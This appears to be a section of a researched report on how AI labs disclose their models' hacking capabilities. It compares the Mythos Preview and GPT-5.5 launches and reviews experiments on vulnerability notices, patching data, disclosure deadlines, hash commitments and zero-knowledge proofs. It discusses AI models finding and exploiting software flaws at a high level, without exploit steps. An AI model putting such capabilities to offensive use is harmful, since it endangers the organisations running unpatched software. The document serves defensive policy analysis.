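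Politicians and rival labs had their own motives for responding. David Sacks, who heads President Trump's council of advisers on technology, said the world had to take the threat seriously but that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". The administration was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios updated its story about the launch to report that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies, and OpenAI soon announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, also with restricted access. Schneier thought OpenAI wanted some of the attention for itself. OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim, because a competitor would want to look equally capable whether or not the danger was real.

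### GPT-5.5, sixteen days later

OpenAI's next major launch was much more ordinary. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 23 April, led with coding, office work and scientific research, and discussed cybersecurity near the end. OpenAI began releasing the model to paying ChatGPT users that day. The company called GPT-5.5 "an incremental but important step" towards AI that could solve cybersecurity problems, and said that its stricter filters might annoy some users at first.

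GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, almost level with Mythos Preview's 83%. Anthropic had presented its model as an emergency and OpenAI had presented its own as an upgrade, but the difference in tone partly reflects a difference in findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability "High" and not "Critical", the level at which a model can attack many well-defended systems without human help. GPT-5.5 spent days searching widely used software, including browsers, and found promising memory flaws, but it never completed a full exploit by itself. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had done so.

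OpenAI also made its outside tests easier to evaluate by naming the testers and reporting what each one found. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts at its long attack scenarios, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. Experts at the US government's CAISI found only a marginal increase in hacking skills over an earlier OpenAI model. The UK's AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. Anthropic's system card contains similar kinds of findings but doesn't name the testers, so readers couldn't contact them with questions.

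The calm tone of OpenAI's launch announcement wasn't simply a matter of company temperament, and OpenAI could have written a more dramatic one. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. An executive who read only the opening of the announcement would have found no reason to approve a security budget.

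The two launches differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of tone on defenders. The models differed in ability, and OpenAI was addressing people whom Anthropic had alarmed two weeks before. The biggest difference was access. Any paying customer could try GPT-5.5, and verified defenders could apply for a version with fewer restrictions, so a security team could run it on its own code and form an opinion in an afternoon. Mythos Preview went to about 50 organisations, and everyone else had to judge Anthropic's claims without trying the model.

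## Do publicity, sender and wording change what gets fixed?

Researchers have run randomized experiments on website owners. They found flaws on thousands of sites, wrote to the owners in different words and under different names, and then scanned the sites to see who had fixed the problem. Nobody can randomly assign AI labs to launch their models with more or less publicity.

The three positions on capability disclosure predict different results. If publicity works by making a danger vivid, stronger wording should get more flaws fixed. If plain reports work, technical detail should do at least as well as strong wording. If defenders mainly want a credible outsider, the sender should matter most. In the experiments, sending a notice usually helped, but who sent it and how it was worded usually made little difference. The main exception was a notice that mentioned fines.

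### A notice that mentions a fine

The biggest effect of wording comes from an experiment by Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found that about 12.7% used Google Analytics, a service that records what visitors do, without switching on an option that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. A German court had ruled that leaving this option off violates privacy rights. The researchers looked up contact details by hand for 4,754 of these sites, run by 4,594 owners, and randomly assigned the owners to receive one of 18 versions of a notice or no notice.

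Each notice came by email or post from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. It described the problem as harm to visitors' privacy, a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data protection law, or a breach that could bring a fine of up to 4% of annual turnover. Owners who had not fixed the problem after a month received a reminder.

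After about two months, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The table gives the percentage for each version.

| Medium and sender | Privacy | Breach of GDPR | Breach and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, private citizen | 36.5 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Email, computer scientists | 33.9 | 53.0 | 60.7 |
| Email, law group | 44.4 | 46.9 | 64.6 |
| Letter, private citizen | 47.1 | 67.0 | 69.1 |
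| Letter, computer scientists | 44.2 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Letter, law group | 55.3 | 58.7 | 76.3 |

The most quoted result is the gap between the best notice, at 76.3%, and the worst, at 33.9%. The two differed in wording, sender and medium. The worst was the computer scientists' email about privacy. Adding the fine raised the rate to 60.7%, having the law group send the email raised it to 64.6%, and sending it as a letter raised it to 76.3%. In this order, wording accounts for about 27 of the 42 points, the letter for 12 and the sender for four. Another order would give a somewhat different split, and each email figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

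The researchers also mistakenly sent the reminder that mentioned the fine to every owner who had received a letter from the law group, so the first two figures in the last row mix two wordings. The 76.3% is unaffected, and the wordings were already ranked in the same order before any reminders went out.

According to Maass and colleagues, owners may ask themselves whether a sender can and will impose consequences. Their follow-up survey gives this some support. Owners rated the private citizen's notices the least trustworthy but acted on them about as often as on other notices. The researchers suspect that some owners wondered why a stranger would pay for a stamp and feared a lawsuit, in which case distrust of the sender's motives helped get the problem fixed.

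But the owners' job was easier than installing most security patches. No attacker was involved, and no other software depended on the setting. The researchers also ran a free checking tool, and owners who used it typically took a little over two hours from their first check to a working fix. More than a third of the owners who complied did so by removing Google Analytics, and nearly a fifth of survey respondents hadn't known that their site used it.

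### Hacked sites and ignored emails

Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, ran a similar experiment on hacked websites. Anyone who typed in the address saw the normal site, but visitors who came through certain search results were sent to a fake pharmacy or an online casino, so an owner might not notice for months. Between April 2022 and November 2023, 581 German owners received notices by email and 205 received none.

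The emails came from a university, from the site's own hosting company (IONOS or GoDaddy), or from the emergency response team of Germany's federal cybersecurity office. The neutral version described the hack and asked the owner to remove it. A second version added a technical consequence, such as the host blocking the site, and the third warned of damage to the site's reputation. Owners who did nothing got a reminder two weeks later.

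Notices helped, cutting the average time to repair to about 40 days, compared with 52 for the control group, but 58% of the notified sites were still hacked after eight weeks. The average ranged only from 39.6 to 41.9 days across the three senders and from 39.0 to 42.6 across the three wordings, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

The researchers then phoned owners who hadn't repaired their sites and interviewed 42 of them. Fourteen had not received the email or could not remember it. Another 11 had read it and taken it for spam. One of them doubted that a federal office would spend time on an unimportant website, and another interviewee said that a subject line promising "important information" was a reason to delete an email. Eleven thought they had already removed the hack. The interviews covered only owners who had failed to fix the problem and were willing to talk,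 so the numbers don't measure how common each reason was among owners in general.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The second experiment didn't test the wording that worked best in the first. Hennig and colleagues asked police cybercrime units and a university law group whether they could mention legal penalties, and learned that German law gave only vague grounds for holding the owner of a hacked site liable. They dropped the idea, partly to avoid frightening people without good reason, so their experiment can't show whether the threat of a fine would have worked on hacked sites.

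One result casts some doubt on the theory that any believable consequence is enough to prompt a fix. One of the two hosting companies told some customers that it would suspend their site after a particular date, which it had the power to do. Yet among the two companies' customers, the technical wording did worse than the other two. The group was small, with 54 notices split between the companies, so this may be chance. An email threatening to suspend an account by a set date may also look just like a phishing email.

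The repair was also harder. Some of the owners Hennig and colleagues interviewed had searched their files and found nothing suspicious. One thought that paying a programmer to search for days would cost more than building a new website. Stronger wording might persuade such an owner that the problem is serious, but it wouldn't make the repair cheaper.

The experiments barely conflict on senders. After notices from the law group, 59.7% of owners fixed the problem, compared with 54.0% after notices from the computer scientists. To detect a gap that small four times out of five, an experiment needs nearly 1,200 sites per sender. Maass and colleagues had about 1,300. Hennig and colleagues had about 110 in their main comparison, because they left out 247 notified sites whose status they could not follow closely enough. That comparison covered 334 sites, fewer than the 400 they had calculated they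 would need. Their data would probably have shown a wording effect as large as the fine's, but they could have missed a moderate one.

### Notices that owners read and set aside

Both experiments tracked what owners fixed, but neither could tell how many had opened the notice. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues followed owners through each step from notice to fix in *Didn't You Hear Me?*. In early 2017 they divided more than 24,000 websites among six kinds of email and a control group. Some sites had exposed a Git repository, a store of source code that can contain passwords. The others ran WordPress, a popular publishing system, with two known flaws that an update would remove.

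About 24% of the notified Git sites fixed the problem, compared with 13% of the control group. For WordPress the figures were about 17% and 14%, and only one of the six emails clearly did better than sending nothing. Oddly, that email came from an impersonal address called "Vulnerability Notification". A digital signature proving who had sent the message didn't help. A friendlier email, which contained no technical detail and asked for the right person to contact, led the largest share of recipients to request the full report but produced the fewest fixes on Git sites.

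One version of the email contained an image that loaded when the recipient opened it. Owners of at least 490 of the 1,548 Git sites in that group opened the email, 129 of those 490 read the full report, and 74% of those readers fixed the flaw. Most owners dropped out before seeing the evidence. WordPress owners who opened the email were less likely to read the report (15%) and much less likely to act after reading it (33%). Stock and colleagues think that Git users tend to be more technical and that many of the WordPress sites were poorly maintained. Only 15 owners replied when asked why they had read the report and done nothing, and six of them didn't think a fix was necessary.

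Distrust came up repeatedly in the survey that followed. Some recipients hadn't heard of Saarland University, didn't want to click on a link from a stranger, or found the message in their spam folder. "I ignored first one as spam/phishing but reacted to the friendly reminder followup," one wrote. Others said they had checked who the researchers were before acting. These responses support putting the evidence in the message itself, as do three earlier experiments that Maass and colleagues list, in which fuller notices led to more fixes.

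*Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues, tested something closer to the choice between an alarming announcement and a technical report. The researchers wrote to owners of sites with outdated or faulty encryption settings. For one fault, an incomplete chain of certificates, half of the notices stressed what would happen to visitors and half explained the technical problem. For two others, the researchers varied whether the subject line was general or specific. None of these choices made a detectable difference. As Maass and colleagues point out, both versions of the certificate notice told owners that browsers might block visitors, so the strongest reason to act was the same in each. The experiment therefore didn't test whether describing a problem as more or less severe matters, though Hennig and colleagues cite it as evidence that it doesn't.

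Website owners trusted a message more when it came from Google than from a university, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two groups fixed their sites. Those who heard from Google, through a service they had signed up for, rated the message 5.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness on average, compared with 4.3 for those who received an unsolicited email from a university. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of Google's name from that of its delivery channel, and only 65 people answered the survey.

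Zeng and colleagues also wrote to sites that used certificates from the security company Symantec, which browsers were about to stop accepting. The notices had no measurable effect, because nearly all the sites acted anyway. Hennig and colleagues report that 90% of the sites, notified or not, had dealt with the problem within 40 days, and that its prominence was a major reason. This is probably the best result for publicity in these experiments, but site owners also faced a deadline, after which visitors would see an error page instead of the site.

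### What the patching records show

The experiments show what caused the fixes, but most of the people in them ran small websites. Records from security companies cover the organisations a lab would want to reach, but publicity was not assigned at random. Famous flaws also tend to be dangerous, and attackers are often already using them.

A listing in CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited flaws is close to outside confirmation, since CISA is a government agency with nothing to sell. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) used scans of more than a million organisations by the security ratings company Bitsight and found that half of the detected KEV flaws were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws.

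Much of that gap may not be due to the listing. Nearly 60% of the KEV flaws in the sample had a critical severity score, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws faster anyway. Comparing flaws of similar severity, Edwards found that organisations fixed critical KEV flaws 2.6 times as fast as other critical ones and high-severity KEV flaws 1.8 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that the listing itself prompts the repair, because an official warning should make the most difference for flaws whose scores had given them low priority.

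Flaws of equal severity can still differ in other ways. CISA lists a flaw only when a remedy exists and attackers have tried to use it, so defenders may have been reacting to the attacks, to press reports about them or to a vendor's own warning. Bitsight could also see only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, mostly on internet-facing systems.

The report's stronger evidence is about the effect of obligation. CISA sets a deadline for fixing each listed flaw, but only US federal agencies have to meet it. They were 63% more likely than other organisations to do so. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, and larger organisations generally fix KEV flaws faster. But the government sector as a whole, which includes states and cities that the deadlines don't bind, was among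 the slower ones. The deadlines are therefore a likely cause of the agencies' better results, which fits the effect of the fine on German website owners.

Even a trusted list doesn't give security teams more time to fix what is on it. The security company Qualys studied more than a billion KEV repair records from 10,000 organisations and found that they were handling 6.5 times as many vulnerabilities as in 2022, according to VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*. Over the same period, the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56% to 63%. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* describes a similar decline in Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which the median time to patch was longer than the previous year's 32 days.

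### Famous flaws

In January 2020 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reported. An attacker could use it to make a malicious program look as if a trusted company had signed it. The NSA, Microsoft and many outside experts told people to patch immediately. Cran (2020), in *Examining Remediation Behavior for CVE-2020-0601*, examined hundreds of randomly selected customers of the security company Kenna and found that they closed half of the detected cases in 18 days, compared with the usual 37.

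Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the NSA's name. A working exploit appeared within a day, which would have hurried security teams regardless of who found the flaw. Cran also asked whether teams had chosen this fix specifically or installed Microsoft's whole monthly release. He had not compared this flaw with the others in that release. If teams fixed those just as quickly, the publicity may have sped up all the fixes, or January may have been a fast month. Comparing January with other months would help distinguish these explanations.

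The security company Secunia argued that hype distorts patching. By its count, vendors patched 600 products within 40 days of Heartbleed and 800 after another OpenSSL flaw in June 2014. After a third flaw in August, they patched only 75 of at least 200 affected products in about a month. In The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo*, Secunia's research director, Kasper Lindgaard, said the August flaw was about as severe as Heartbleed. The article infers that nothing got done because nobody was publicizing it.

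The numbers only weakly support that argument. The June flaw was far less famous than Heartbleed, yet vendors patched more products for it. Secunia gave no total of affected products for either of the first two flaws, so nobody can compare the shares that were patched. Secunia's severity rating was a judgement, and vendors may have reached a different one. The counts cover patches that vendors released and don't show whether customers installed them. Secunia also sold software for managing the less famous flaws, so it had a commercial reason to make the argument.

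### Headlines and the security team

For *Stop the Presses*, the scanner company Tenable asked security chiefs and analysts whether news coverage had affected their work. Most described some disruption, and they most often mentioned a flaw in the web software Struts2 and the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre.

Security teams' responses to publicity depended on the patch. Help Net Security's *How mainstream media coverage affects vulnerability management* reports that when a patch was easy to install, some teams welcomed the attention as a quick way to show their value, even if the flaw wasn't critical. With Meltdown and Spectre, executives demanded quick action before teams had enough information to judge the risk, and the patches came slowly and sometimes caused problems. Many teams decided afterwards to install patches more slowly. The publicity contributed to that decision, though the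 faulty patches may have contributed more.

The teams also reported getting better at explaining risk to executives and working with other departments. One participant said in Dark Reading's *When Perceived Cybersecurity Risk Outweighs Reality* that with repeatable processes, a famous flaw becomes "a non-fire drill event".

These interviews can show how publicity reaches a security team, but not how often it helps. The question prompted people to recall disruption, and a flaw that the team patched without difficulty is easy to forget. The interviewees' accounts also don't include patching times.

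Tenable gives an example of why a link between press coverage and patching is hard to interpret. Atlassian, which makes the Confluence workplace software, published a fix for a serious flaw on 20 March 2019. Journalists took it up only after exploit code was public and attackers were using it, so any faster patching that coincided with the coverage would be at least partly a response to the attacks. According to Tenable's researchers, the press was also covering nearly every noteworthy vulnerability by 2019, so coverage no longer helped teams much in deciding which flaws to fix first.

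### From website owners to security teams

Unlike a bakery with a hacked website, a bank's security department knows what a CVE is, has a process for ranking flaws, and won't mistake a warning from Microsoft for spam. So the most discouraging results, on unopened emails and senders from unknown universities, probably matter least for a capability disclosure from a famous AI company. The Git owners are a better guide, and most of them acted on the technical report once they had read it.

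But professionals also leave flaws unfixed after reading a notice. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries. Most received vulnerability notices routinely and knew how to deal with them. They would remove a phishing page from a customer's site, but considered the flaw that had let the attacker in to be the customer's problem. Hosting fees were too low to pay for more, and new break-ins happened every day. In other studies, customers often undervalued their sites or lacked the skills to secure them. A better-written notice wouldn't settle who should do the work or pay for it.

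For three of the four faults in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, sites among the million most popular were less likely than other sites to fix the problem. The researchers speculate that large organisations have more complicated systems and make decisions more slowly, or that the message reached somebody in marketing.

The gap between stated trust and action probably does carry over to AI disclosures. Website owners said they trusted Google more than a university, and a university more than a private citizen, but their repairs followed those preferences weakly or not at all. Security chiefs' survey answers about whether they believe a lab or think its launch was marketing are therefore poor evidence of what their teams will do.

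The size of the effects is the finding that carries over least to capability disclosures. Every experiment told owners about a specific fault on their own site, and most of the notices described a specific remedy. A capability disclosure does neither, and the general changes it asks for take months and compete with other work. The 47-point gap between notified German owners and the control group came from a personal notice about a small task, so a lab can't expect a similar effect from a blog post.

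Warning of consequences might also be effective in AI capability disclosures, because large organisations take legal duties seriously and the federal deadlines seem to work. An AI lab can't fine anyone, but it could tell defenders which existing rules require the measures it recommends, and regulators or insurers could add requirements of their own. Invoking a penalty that doesn't apply would be dishonest, and Hennig and colleagues were right to refuse to do so.

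### An experiment that could settle it

A security company that already scans its customers' systems could test the three positions directly by randomly dividing those customers into four groups and sending them versions of a real capability disclosure. The first group would get a dramatic announcement, the second a plain technical report, and the third the same report with a named outside tester's findings. The fourth would get the warning some weeks later, as the comparison group did in the Heartbleed experiment. All versions would recommend the same measures. Within each group, half the messages would go to an executive and half to the head of security.

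The company would then measure how fast each organisation patched critical flaws over the next six months and how many unnecessary services it left exposed to the internet. It should also track less publicised flaws, because a team that speeds up on one problem may neglect another. A survey could record whether recipients believed the warning, to show how closely belief correlates with action.

The experiment would need about 1,500 organisations per group, or roughly 6,000 in all, to detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share that take a given measure. Detecting a ten-point rise would need only about 400 per group. Both sample sizes are feasible, since Qualys had records from 10,000 organisations. Testing whether executives and security chiefs respond to different versions would need several times more organisations.

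Such an experiment could randomise which message people receive, but not their exposure to news coverage. If a launch is widely reported, the comparison group will see the coverage too, and people who received the technical report will read it with the headlines in mind. The company could brief its customers before the launch, but that would test a private warning rather than public alarm. To test publicity itself, a vendor could randomly choose which of several equally severe flaws to promote, then see whether customers fixed the promoted ones sooner. That would work only for products whose patches customers install one at a time, and the vendor would have to accept giving less attention to flaws that are just as dangerous.

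## What can be said before the fixes are ready

The site owners in the notification experiments could already fix the faults they heard about, so the researchers had little reason to withhold details. An AI lab that has found unpatched flaws is in a harder position, because a working exploit would convince almost any sceptic but attackers could also use it.

Carlini and colleagues could not describe over 99% of the flaws they found because the flaws had not been patched, and patches were still lacking after Mythos Preview launched. On a dashboard dated 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws that it had reported to the maintainers of the affected software. As far as the company knew, the maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about one in eight.

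### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM about serious weaknesses in their processors. A malicious program could use the flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, to read data in a computer's memory that it wasn't allowed to access. No single patch would end the problem. Software updates could reduce the danger, but Intel also had to change the design of its chips.

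Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave the chipmakers 90 days to fix the flaws, later extended the deadline, and let them decide whether to tell governments, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. The companies settled on 9 January 2018 as the day to publish, but The Register reported the story about a week early. Intel told US-CERT, the government team that warned the public and companies about cyber threats, only after that report, on 3 January, according to techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*.

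Intel said it had seen no need to tell the authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws. It said it had decided this after consulting the CERT guide to coordinated disclosure, among other protocols. The lack of exploitation was a good reason to keep the flaws out of the newspapers, but it did not justify leaving out US-CERT, whose staff could have used the time to prepare their warnings.

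Within weeks, a House committee wrote to Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft to ask who had proposed the embargo and how the silence had affected critical infrastructure and other technology companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Later in the year, the chairmen of the House and Senate commerce committees, Greg Walden and John Thune, argued in a letter to CERT/CC that late disclosure "can significantly increase the risks" for companies that have to test patches at length before installing them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* quotes the letter.

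The embargo helped some people outside it. Amazon said it had concentrated on protections for Linux and for Xen, a program that lets several virtual machines share one computer. Both are free software that other companies run, so Amazon's work could also protect its competitors' customers. But a hospital or a small hosting company had to start planning on the day the news broke, months after the largest companies had. It is unclear whether a larger group would have kept the secret for even half as long.

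CERT/CC also changed its public advice on the flaws within days of its first note, from replacing the processor to installing updates. The original advice was technically defensible, since only new hardware would remove the cause, but it was no use to an administrator with 4,000 working computers.

Spectre and Meltdown also show a risk of giving vulnerabilities memorable names. Heartbleed's name helped engineers get approval for an update that was ready to install. Spectre and Meltdown brought the demands for quick action that Tenable's interviewees described, but staff had little ready to install. A capability disclosure comes without a patch, so it is closer to Spectre and Meltdown than to Heartbleed.

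### Exploit code before the patch

Some researchers publish exploit code before a patch exists, arguing that it proves the flaw is real and pushes people to deal with it. Volume 7 of the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, commissioned by the security company Kenna, tested this argument. It covered almost 60,000 CVEs published between 2017 and 2020, using repair records from nearly 500 organisations and attack data, much of it from the security company Fortinet.

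When exploit code came out before the patch, attack activity occurred an average of 98 days earlier (median 90) than when the code came out afterwards. An earlier edition, with less data, put the average at 47 days. Cyentia warned readers not to focus too much on the exact number, because the gap between the two groups grows the longer they are observed.

Defenders didn't move earlier to make up for the earlier attacks. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did. Cyentia also considered whether the attacks only looked earlier because published code had helped security companies write detection rules sooner, but the rules tended to arrive later when the code came first. Less than 0.2% of recorded attack activity fell on the first day a rule was in use, so the rules weren't revealing many attacks already under way.

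Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code also drew almost 15 times as much activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations. Cyentia's percentages imply that attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of the rest.

Cyentia tested only two other explanations for the 98 days, so its statement that it had ruled out all others goes too far. It did not test whether people publish early code mainly for flaws that attackers already want or are already using, in which case the attacks would have come early anyway. Because nobody assigned the code at random, the same doubt applies to the 15-fold difference.

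The comparison of repair times also has a flaw. Cyentia counted from the date the CVE was published, so if exploit code came out before the patch, part of the extra ten days may be time customers spent waiting for the vendor. People who publish code early mostly hope to hurry vendors, but Cyentia measured how fast customers installed fixes, so it remains an open question whether early code makes vendors write patches sooner. Still, the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of any benefit, and a lab would need a very good reason to publish working code for an unpatched vulnerability.

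Cyentia studied exploit code for flaws in specific products, so its findings don't imply that a lab should keep quiet about what its model can do.

### Shorter deadlines

A disclosure deadline limits how long a vendor can leave a flaw unfixed without its customers hearing about it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that must hold for the period of secrecy to protect anyone. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The vendor must be able to patch it before somebody else finds it. And attackers must need more time to turn a released patch into an exploit than most customers need to install the update. In November 2026 two organisations that report large numbers of flaws decided that AI had undermined these conditions and shortened their deadlines.

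Project Zero was the first to change its disclosure policy. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, then normally waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that customers could install the patch. Cyentia had praised this added delay as the kind its data supported. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was dropping the extra 30 days. It now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. This period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

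Silvanovich argued that language models can work back from a patch to the flaw it repairs so quickly that defenders should plan for exploits to appear at once. She called this assumption a "reasonable, though imperfect" picture of attackers. If so, staying silent after releasing a patch protects few people and may lead customers to think they have time to install it. Attackers are also now more likely to find the original flaw on their own. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

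The vendors Project Zero consulted objected that a sudden change would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands while companies were still learning to work faster. They also thought engineers would fix flaws with a Project Zero deadline before more dangerous ones without it, which is the complaint Red Hat made about logos. And they thought a company that couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing the change in over 14 months. It will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

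Three days later Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports it sends on or after 1 January 2027. The company gave much the same reason, that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and said it was already seeing more of this. Independent discovery is not new, since Heartbleed and the processor flaws each had more than one finder, but Anthropic claims, without giving figures, that it has become common enough to make three months of secrecy unrealistic.

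The two policies differ on severity and on what happens after a patch. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix worse flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity is the wrong test, because it affects how much damage a flaw does, not whether attackers will find it. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a delay that Project Zero has just abolished.

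Anthropic's cushion makes sense if many attackers still can't turn a patch into an exploit without help, and Project Zero's decision makes sense if nearly all of them can. Cyentia's data end in 2020, before language models could do this work, so they can't show which is the case. In the meantime, defenders also need the details to check whether they are exposed.

OpenAI sets no fixed dates for publishing the flaws it reports. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), reports stay private by default, and the company usually publishes only when the vendor or maintainer agrees. The policy lists exceptions, including evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Maintainers may find this easier to work with, but outsiders have no date by which they can expect to see the evidence behind a claim about what OpenAI's models have found.

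A fixed date also lets everyone see when a lab misses it. In early summer, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of its findings for *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He counted ten that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and another 168 that would reach it within a month. He also found that the policy seemed to contradict itself. In one place Anthropic aimed to share details at the deadline or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, and in another it would wait 45 days after the patch.

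The current text of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still contains both statements, with shorter periods. Perhaps "details" and "full technical details" mean different things, but the policy doesn't define either. In November the company acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers responsible 30 more days. Volunteers with a long queue of reports may well deserve the time, but defenders did not get the evidence by the date they had been promised.

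### Hash commitments

A lab that can't yet publish its evidence can publish a cryptographic hash of it, as Carlini and colleagues did. When the lab later releases the evidence, readers can check that it existed by the date of the hash and hasn't changed since.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an imaginary mail program called Pigeon. She wants to prove later that she knew about it today, without telling anyone now which program is affected.

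1. She writes down the finding: "Pigeon 4.2 lets a stranger read the address book."
2. She adds a long string of random characters to the end.
3. She puts the whole text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short code of fixed length. Suppose the code begins with 5c0e.
4. She publishes the code and keeps the text secret.
5. When Pigeon's makers have released a patch, she publishes the text, including the random characters. Anybody can put it through the same function and see that the code matches.

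The method depends on a good hash function, where nobody can work backwards from the code to the text or find a second text that produces the same code. If the researcher later changed "4.2" to "4.3", the codes would no longer match.

The random characters stop people from guessing the sentence. Without them, an attacker who suspects that it names one of 1,000 programs and one of 50 common kinds of flaw would have only 50,000 sentences to try, and a laptop could hash them all in less than a second. Adding the random characters forces the attacker to guess those too, which is infeasible if there are enough of them.

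For the launch, Carlini and colleagues published hash codes for flaws and exploits in web browsers, Linux, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and other targets. They promised to replace each code with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anthropic later built a public list of codes, which it calls a ledger. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each hashed document contains, from the project's name to the steps for reproducing the flaw. The documents don't include random text. Leaving it out is probably safe for long reports, because nobody is likely to guess several paragraphs word for word, but it would be a weakness in a short one.

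A matching code proves that the document existed, unchanged, when the code became public, but it proves nothing about the flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Even a genuine report could describe a bug that is harmless in practice, or one that a person found rather than the model.

A dishonest lab could cheat more subtly by publishing codes for 100 guesses, waiting to see which five came true, and revealing only those. Anthropic's rules for the ledger deal with this reasonably well. Anthropic never removes a code, and withdrawn findings stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the entries that never led to anything. The ledger held 7,349 entries on 2 November. Its "date committed" column is less useful, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the code. Outsiders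 can rely only on the date the code became public.

Only people who have seen the reports can provide evidence that the flaws are real. By November, six outside security companies engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. The confirmed findings include flaws that were already known and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this outside review.

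On launch day, the codes gave defenders very little reason to change their minds. They made bluffing riskier for Anthropic, because opening an empty file later would embarrass the company. But that risk is real only if Anthropic opens the files on schedule and someone checks them, so Garrity's count of overdue entries is important.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard illustration uses two balls that are identical except that one is red and one is green. A colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. You then say whether they swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row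 is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

Mathematicians can do the same for statements about computer programs, and in spring 2026 Google's Quantum AI group used such a proof to support a claim about breaking elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and many other systems. A large enough quantum computer could break it, though none exists yet. The group had designed a quantum circuit, in effect the program for the attack, that would need a smaller machine than earlier designs. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, one version needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units such a computer works with, and at most 90 million of the operations that account for most of the computing resources used.

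Publishing the circuit would have let other experts check those numbers, but it would also have given the design to anyone who builds such a machine. So the group withheld the circuit and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof lets outsiders verify the claims without the company leaking details of the attack. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, called this a reasonable use of zero-knowledge proofs for a problem with "no good precedent".

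The proof covers the circuit. Whether and when anyone can build a suitable quantum computer is an engineering question, which readers have to judge from other evidence.

Within about two weeks, Trail of Bits, the company that had reviewed the AMD flaws, found mistakes in the software that Google had used to produce its proof. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company used those mistakes to prove falsely that it had a circuit that beat Google's on every measure. Google repaired the software, and its scientific claims still stood.

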